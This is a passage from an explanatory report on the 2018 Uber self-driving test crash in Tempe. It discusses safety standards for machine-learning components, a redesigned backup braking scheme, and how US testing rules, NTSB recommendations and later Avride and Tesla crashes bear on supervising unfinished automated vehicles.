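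For Uber ATG, people crossing between junctions were a known hazardous scenario, since the company trained its operators to expect them. Uber ATG may not have known the effect of a changing label, but an engineer could have discovered it by checking what path the software predicted for a moving object just after its label changed. The software would often have predicted that the object would stay still. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, and after 18 violations of the phone policy, it was foreseeable that an operator would look at a phone.

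### Backups for software that learns

Neither kind of standard covers how to build a safety function with machine learning. ISO and the IEC address this in TR 5469, a technical report that offers guidance but no binding requirements. Its text is available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

TR 5469 classifies an AI system by technology class and usage level. The technology is Class I if existing safety standards can cover it fully, Class II if they cover it partly and extra methods can fill the gap, and Class III if no known method can cover it well enough. Deep learning models probably belong in Class II or III. Usage levels range from A1, where the AI makes decisions within a safety function, to D, where engineers have separated the AI from the safety function sufficiently that it has no effect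 on it. For Class III technology, the report offers a recognised route only at level D.

The ADS worked at level A1 because its own perception determined whether it braked in an emergency. The published record does not settle whether that perception was Class III. If it was, TR 5469 would have given Uber ATG no recognised way to claim credit for the emergency response.

The report describes three architectures, which developers can combine:

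- A monitor watches the learned component and switches to a simpler backup built without AI when it detects trouble. The backup may do nothing more than shut the machine down.
- A conventional supervisor confines the learned component to a range of safe actions. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage.
- Several learned components work in parallel, and a voting mechanism combines their answers.

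A monitor that checks how confident a neural network is may miss the network's worst errors, because neural networks are often wrong with high confidence. If a safety cage limits the learned component too tightly, the component behaves like the cage and adds nothing. Parallel networks can make the same mistake, so the report recommends varying their training data, sensors, labelling methods and development teams.

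The monitor on a moving machine must also step in while the safe state is still within reach, because momentum can carry the machine into danger after the backup has taken over. Uber ATG's design did not meet this condition. Its one-second wait ended with the SUV less than four metres from Herzberg, too close for any backup to stop it in time.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a level D arrangement that includes human operators. An AI forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown, which the AI cannot influence, closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The shutdown still works if the forecast is wrong or the operators miss it. On Mill Avenue, City Safety could have served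 the same purpose as the shutdown.

The comparison is limited because a car has no safe state as simple as power-off. Closing a valve is disruptive but safe, whereas a car that stops hard in moving traffic can create a new danger.

### The Tempe car redesigned

Applied to Uber ATG's vehicle, these patterns lead to a design like the following. The thresholds are illustrative.

The ADS keeps its learned perception and does the ordinary driving. A small conventional program runs beside it and does not use object classifications. The program takes the position of every object already on the roadway, keeps the object's full history, and assumes that it will continue at its present speed and direction. If that path crosses the car's, the program calculates the deceleration needed to stop in time. It alerts the operator if that figure reaches 3 m/s² and brakes by itself, as hard as necessary, if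 it reaches 4.5 m/s².

With the SUV travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the alert would have come 67 metres from the point of impact, about 3.5 seconds before Herzberg reached it. By then the lidar had been detecting her for more than a second and a half. Automatic braking would have begun at 44 metres, with about 2.4 seconds left. Even if the brakes took a quarter of a second to respond, the SUV would have needed to decelerate at a little over 5 m/s² to stop in time, and it could achieve 9 m/s² on that road.

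City Safety would stay on as a second backup, with radars that no longer interfered. Uber ATG would also cap the speed at 40 mph, because City Safety worked for pedestrians only up to about 43 mph. Uber ATG would then be choosing operating limits to suit the weakest backup, instead of setting the limits first and fitting the backup in afterwards.

When two channels command the brakes at the same time, the car applies the harder request. The ADS can add braking but cannot cancel any, and its steering and acceleration do not count as a driver's actions. While a backup is braking, the ADS must stay in its lane, so that a swerve does not use up the grip the brakes need. This rule prevents some swerves that would have worked, but on Mill Avenue it would have blocked the plan to pass Herzberg on the right. The operator has more authority than the ADS and can brake harder or steer away at any time.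 If the car has stopped unnecessarily, she can release the brakes by pressing firmly on the accelerator.

The part that compares the requests needs the most careful engineering, because every braking command passes through it and a fault in it could disable all the backups at once. It can be simple enough to test thoroughly.

The safeguards in this car would still share weaknesses. The label-blind program uses the same lidar as the ADS, so a lidar failure would blind both and leave only City Safety, which has its own sensors. All the channels use the same brakes. None of them would have enough time to stop for a child who runs out from behind a parked van. A person who walks briskly towards the car's lane and then stops would trigger needless braking, the danger Uber ATG's engineers had worried about. Whatever the architecture, setting the thresholds means trading late braking against needless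 braking.

The redesign would not clearly qualify for level D either, because the ADS would still set the car's speed and its distance from other people, and so determine how often and how urgently the backup had to act. TR 5469 has a lower level, C, for AI that affects a safety system indirectly in this way. Whether a speed cap and a program that the ADS cannot overrule provide enough separation is a matter of judgement.

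### The standards in late 2026

TR 5469's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be a technical specification and, unlike the report, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The second part will give guidance and the third examples. The comment period on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and wrote that no standard yet existed for putting AI into safety-critical systems.

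The counterpart for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, is further along. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is faster to publish and more provisional than a full standard. Developers use it together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how they can turn weaknesses found under ISO 21448 into requirements for the AI. For Uber ATG, one such requirement might have been that the system keep an object's recorded movement when it changed the object's label.

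Under UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, the developer instead writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The standard lists what the argument has to address. *From bits to atoms*, an October 2026 survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, cites the third edition, which dates from 2023.

None of these documents specifies how much risk reduction a developer can credit to a human supervisor. Under TR 5469, risk reduction can include non-technical measures and has to take human factors into account, but the report assigns no value to a person's vigilance. The project descriptions for TS 22440 cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI, and AI as a development tool, but don't mention a supervisor. Under ISO/PAS 8800, requirements for the AI come from an analysis of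 the whole vehicle, so any credit for the driver is already included in ISO 26262's estimate of controllability. UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so a developer following it cannot rely on a driver to watch the road.

A newer project is meant to supply more figures. 王 (2026) reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that Chinese and American experts are jointly leading work on an international standard for AI safety in cars, because existing standards contain only general principles. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, mentioned a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours of operation for automated driving, which developers would then divide among the AI subsystems.

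The Uber fleet drove the crash route 50,000 times, which would have taken roughly 20,000 hours at the crash trip's pace of about 23.5 minutes a lap. That limit would have allowed about two failures in those hours. Two would be very few for an unfinished system if a failure is any error that a backup has to correct, but far too many if only deaths count.

### What the standards would have caught

An assessor using these documents would have had firm grounds to object that the Tempe car's emergency response was not independent of the software it was meant to back up, and that nobody had measured how often operators failed. IEC 61508 also requires an analysis of the effects on safety before anyone modifies a safety-related system. Switching off City Safety and removing the second operator would each have needed a written justification, if Uber ATG had counted them as part of that system. The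 analysis has to consider the remaining safeguards, and both changes increased the reliance on a single operator.

Under these standards, the developer decides what counts as part of the system. Uber ATG described the second operator's job as data-gathering, so removing that operator would have needed no safety analysis under that description. The developer also lists the scenarios, estimates how many drivers could avoid a collision, judges whether two channels are independent enough and decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. A company that believed its operators were watching the road could have made each of those judgements in good faith and still approved the design.

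In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned software components in safety-critical uses.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are also difficult to apply to this case because they cover vehicles in series production, and Uber ATG's cars were modified prototypes. ISO 26262 covered the SUV's factory brakes but not the experimental system that replaced the driver.

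## Rules for testing with a human supervisor since the crash

Safety standards leave most judgements about a test car's backups to the company that built it. A public authority could have checked those judgements before the cars went onto the road, but in March 2018 neither the federal government nor Arizona did.

### Oversight in March 2018

By then NHTSA had published two versions of its guidance on automated vehicles. The second, from September 2017, named 12 safety areas, including data recording and how a car falls back to a safe state. It encouraged developers to describe their approach to each in a safety self-assessment. Developers did not have to write one, and NHTSA did not evaluate the ones it received. The guidance on supervising operators only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring a driver's engagement was "reasonable and appropriate". When the NTSB wrote its final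 report, 16 developers had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California. Uber ATG submitted its own in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

Arizona required a written statement only for cars with nobody inside, and developers had up to 60 days after the first test to file it. Uber ATG always had somebody in the driver's seat and never filed anything.

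Eight days after the crash, the governor had the state's transport department suspend Uber ATG's testing, but he did not change the rules. In October 2018 he ordered the creation of an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and advise on policy. In November 2019 any other developer could still test in Arizona the same way Uber ATG had.

### Permits in California and Pennsylvania

California has required a permit to test self-driving cars since 2014. To test with an operator on board, a developer had to give its operators special training, test the system in controlled conditions first and make sure the operator was either driving or actively monitoring the system. It could not charge passengers. Officials could ask for more documents before approving an application. Testing without anyone on board required a separate, stricter permit, which only Waymo held in January 2019.

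California also made developers report every year how often their systems disengaged. The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk, who argued that this rule rewards the wrong behaviour, since a developer can improve its figure by letting the software carry on where a more cautious design would hand back control. A count of disengagements also would not have revealed the failure on Mill Avenue in time, because the ADS stayed engaged until just before the impact.

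Pennsylvania, where Uber ATG also tested, had no testing guidance before the crash. Its transport department published some in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the crash and Uber ATG's way of testing had significantly influenced them. Applicants had to submit either the federal self-assessment or a risk plan for the state, and explain how they would deal with operators' fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 mph, they needed either a second operator in the front seat or enhanced training for a single operator.

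The process was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied. The department asked each of them for more information before granting a permit. All six put two people in each car, although the guidance allowed one.

If Arizona had adopted the 25 mph rule, Uber ATG could still have kept a single operator at 45 mph by training her further. Pennsylvania meant training in driving performance, but the Tempe operator's driving skill was never the problem. The request for a plan to prevent inattention comes closer to addressing what went wrong, but Uber ATG could have filled in that part of the form because it had a phone ban and a camera in every cabin.

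### The six recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It sent its six recommendations in letters dated 11 December 2019 and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2019).

| Number | Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an unfinished ADS on public roads | No closing date listed |
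| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including whether the developer monitors its operators' engagement adequately | No closing date listed |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | No closing date listed |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit | No closing date listed |
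| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to take the same two steps as Arizona | Closed 15 December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Finish its safety management system | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The dates come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary that includes closures as late as September 2024. The four recommendations without a date are the ones that would have had a public authority vet developers before they test on public roads, and they appear to still be open.

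The two closures are only weak evidence about whether testing became safer. The association represents state officials and can only advise them, and the NTSB still writes that many states have no requirements for managing the risks of testing. The NTSB closed the recommendation to Uber ATG more than three years after Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora. In its summary, the NTSB says the safety management system "would have addressed" the risks, which suggests that Uber ATG never finished it.

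NHTSA answered on 6 March 2020, within the 90 days. It declined to make the reports compulsory and asked the NTSB to record its response as acceptable.

### Federal rules in late 2026

NHTSA still does not require a developer to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads. The main federal change has been a standing order, issued by NHTSA in 2021, that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The agency uses the reports to decide which possible defects to investigate.

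The public has not always been able to read these reports in full. Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the written accounts of its crashes as confidential business information, and removed that restriction from its older reports only in May 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

NHTSA also plans performance requirements. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency wanted to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The first step, a request for public comment, was due in October 2026. As NHTSA has described them, the tests would measure how well the software drives, but not how a company supervises an unfinished system or the person watching it.

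At the same time, NHTSA is removing rules written with human drivers in mind. It has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few of its Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had certified the cars itself, as American manufacturers do. NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind the certification the same day, according to its *OVSC Resume* (2026).

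A 2024 federal rule will require new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians, a safeguard the Tempe car came with. The original deadline was September 2029, but NHTSA has since moved to delay it, as announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Uber ATG broke no federal standard by turning off Volvo's system, but the braking will be required equipment on a new car that a developer converts after the deadline.

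### State rules in late 2026

Arizona's legislature wrote the governor's approach into law in 2021. A developer must submit a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police if its car has nobody inside, but not if a licensed driver who can take over is on board.

Texas, where several companies now test, has taken a similar approach. A law that took effect in September 2025 requires companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before they carry passengers or goods in vehicles without a human driver. Companies that keep a driver in the vehicle do not need this authorisation.

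California still requires a permit for testing, with or without a human supervisor. Pennsylvania made its approval process compulsory in a 2022 law that also allowed vehicles with nobody inside.

Arizona and Texas still require less of developers when a person is on board. This is sensible if that person is an effective safeguard, but neither state checks that before testing begins.

### The guidance for test drivers

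The closest thing to a standard for operators is J3018, a set of guidelines from SAE International, the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation. The first edition was published in March 2015, three years before the crash, and was written for tests supervised by a person in the vehicle. According to the NTSB, it covered how to train and oversee that person, how to move from simple routes to harder ones, and when and how the operator or the system should disengage. It set no performance criteria or test procedures.

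SAE revised the document in December 2020. The new edition covers prototypes overseen by a test driver inside the vehicle, but not remote driving or supervision from outside the vehicle. Following it is voluntary unless a state or a contract requires it.

### In the driver's seat

The start-up Avride tests about 200 automated cars in Texas with an operator in the driver's seat. It has offered rides to the public in Dallas since December 2025, partly through Uber's ride-hailing platform. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after Avride reported a series of crashes under the standing order.

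NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the case, lists 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. In each crash, the ADS was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat. The videos show cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow-moving traffic, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane.

Avride recalled its software that August. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride submitted, covers 223 vehicles and refers to 21 incidents, five more than the opening notice. According to the report, the cars could veer or merge into the next lane without keeping a safe distance from a vehicle there. The ADS sometimes made these manoeuvres "with high confidence", and the operator could have too little warning to intervene.

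By a rough estimate, that time can be about 1.7 seconds. Two cars of ordinary width driving side by side in 12-foot lanes are about 1.7 metres apart, and a car changing lanes moves sideways at about 1 metre per second. The supervisors in Merat and Jamson's simulator needed about 2.4 seconds to respond. An operator who was watching the road could therefore still have been too late, and there is no indication in NHTSA's notice or the recall report that Avride's operators were distracted.

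Avride corrected the steering behaviour in software updates that reached every affected car by 27 April 2026, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. After NHTSA asked for more information, the company added a collision warning for the operator in a release dated 14 July. Like Uber ATG, Avride relied on the operator as the main protection against the software's mistakes and improved the car's warnings to the operator only after crashes.

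### In the passenger seat and at a remote desk

When Tesla launched robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, it used about a dozen cars with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The observer usually sat on the passenger side, without a brake pedal. From there, the observer could ask the car to stop but, unlike the Tempe operator, could not brake or steer.

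Tesla reported 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with the ADS engaged and a safety monitor present, according to Electrek. The newsletter EVwire puts the average speed at 5.9 mph and says that none caused major injuries. The total includes crashes that no supervisor could have prevented, such as one in which another car rear-ended a stationary Tesla.

Some of the crashes happened while a person was driving. Tesla employees can take control of a car from a distance, and Electrek describes three cases in which such a remote operator hit something:

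- In July 2025 a car would not move forward and the monitor asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026 a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In Houston in 2026 a car stopped on a dead-end street. The remote operator steered it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph, as Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports.

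In at least two of these Tesla crashes, the car had already stopped, unlike on Mill Avenue, where the software kept driving and needed a person to stop it. A remote operator sees the road only through the car's cameras, over a connection that adds some delay, which may be why these low-speed manoeuvres went wrong.

The first two cars also had a monitor inside, who was behind the wheel according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Each car had two people responsible for it, and neither prevented the crash. The monitor may have trusted the colleague who had just taken over, but the short accounts in the crash reports do not show whether this happened. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, finds five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's more recent data. The newsletter is strongly critical of Tesla, and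 an intervention is not necessarily the cause of a crash.

These figures can't show how good supervisors are at their job, because companies have to report the crashes that supervisors fail to prevent but not the ones they do prevent. Ten crashes could be a poor record for a supervisor who had to step in 20 times and an excellent one for a supervisor who had to step in 10,000 times. Supervisors may be catching most of the software's serious errors, but the reports wouldn't show it.

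Other companies have removed the human supervisor. Aurora, which bought Uber ATG, runs driverless trucks on ten commercial routes. According to Walford, it started running them after completing an internal safety case, the kind of argument that UL 4600 calls for.

### What became of the lessons of Tempe

Some of what the NTSB wanted is now mandatory in at least one place. The crash was part of the reason for Pennsylvania's rules. Developers nationwide must also report crashes to NHTSA, which the NTSB did not recommend after Tempe. The pedestrian braking requirement will affect test cars indirectly, through the vehicles that developers convert.

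All six developers in Pennsylvania used two operators in 2019 without being required to, but this did not become a general rule. NHTSA's notice describes an operator in the driver's seat of Avride's cars and mentions no second one, and Tesla's monitors apparently worked alone in the car. Uber ATG adopted eye-tracking cameras after the crash, but the NTSB notes that no federal performance standard exists for driver monitoring systems.

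No federal rule requires a developer to warn its operator in time to act or to measure how often operators miss hazards. Avride's recall shows that a company can still carry paying customers on public roads, relying partly on an operator to keep them safe, before it has given that operator an adequate collision warning.

### Should someone approve the tests first?

NHTSA explained in its 2020 letter why it declined the recommendations. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information in a self-assessment. It considered voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest" route to transparency and safety, and did not think compulsory reports were appropriate at that time. NHTSA (2020) wrote that it would reconsider the recommendations once understanding had improved.

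Supporters of a lighter approach also argue that delaying automated vehicles could lead to more road deaths. The day after the NTSB adopted its report on Tempe, Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018 (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). He said that human error accounts for most such deaths and that automation could prevent many. If automated vehicles eventually prevented one death in ten, each month of delay in adopting them would mean about 300 more deaths. A permit office that lacks expertise could add months while reviewing documents it cannot judge, and the paperwork would burden small developers more than large ones.

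That calculation assumes that the permit is holding the technology back and that the technology will be safer. The second assumption is still in dispute. Walford reports a Hunter College analysis that found Waymo's cars across the country have serious crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York City's for-hire drivers. The analysis compares a fleet spread over several cities with drivers in only one, so it does not settle the matter either.

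An unsafe test can delay a developer for longer than a review does. Pennsylvania questioned all six of its applicants, and all six went on to test there. Uber ATG, which nobody had questioned in Arizona, stopped testing on public roads for about nine months after the crash.

The NTSB agreed with NHTSA that nobody had a standard way to measure how well an ADS perceives the road, but drew the opposite conclusion, that a regulator therefore has to look at the whole test, including the protections around the software. An official can easily check many of these without a theory of machine perception, such as whether the factory emergency brake is on and what the car does if the operator fails to respond. The board had also told the Department of Transportation in 2018 that "on-road testing by manufacturers of new technology cannot serve to demonstrate safety".

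NHTSA usually acts after it finds evidence of a defect. Sumwalt criticised this approach as reactive when he described the agency's response to an earlier recommendation on driver-assistance systems. In the Avride case, crash reports led investigators to a fault within months, and a recall made it public. But the method relied on Avride's cars crashing first, and they might have hit a pedestrian.

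There is also little evidence that permits prevent crashes. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether state rules improved safety, and it warned that California's and Pennsylvania's rules might not be the best models. A review of documents would probably have missed some of the problems at Uber ATG, because its written policies banned phones and provided for random video checks.

A reviewer who asked for records of those checks would have had a better chance, because Uber ATG could not have shown how often it made them.
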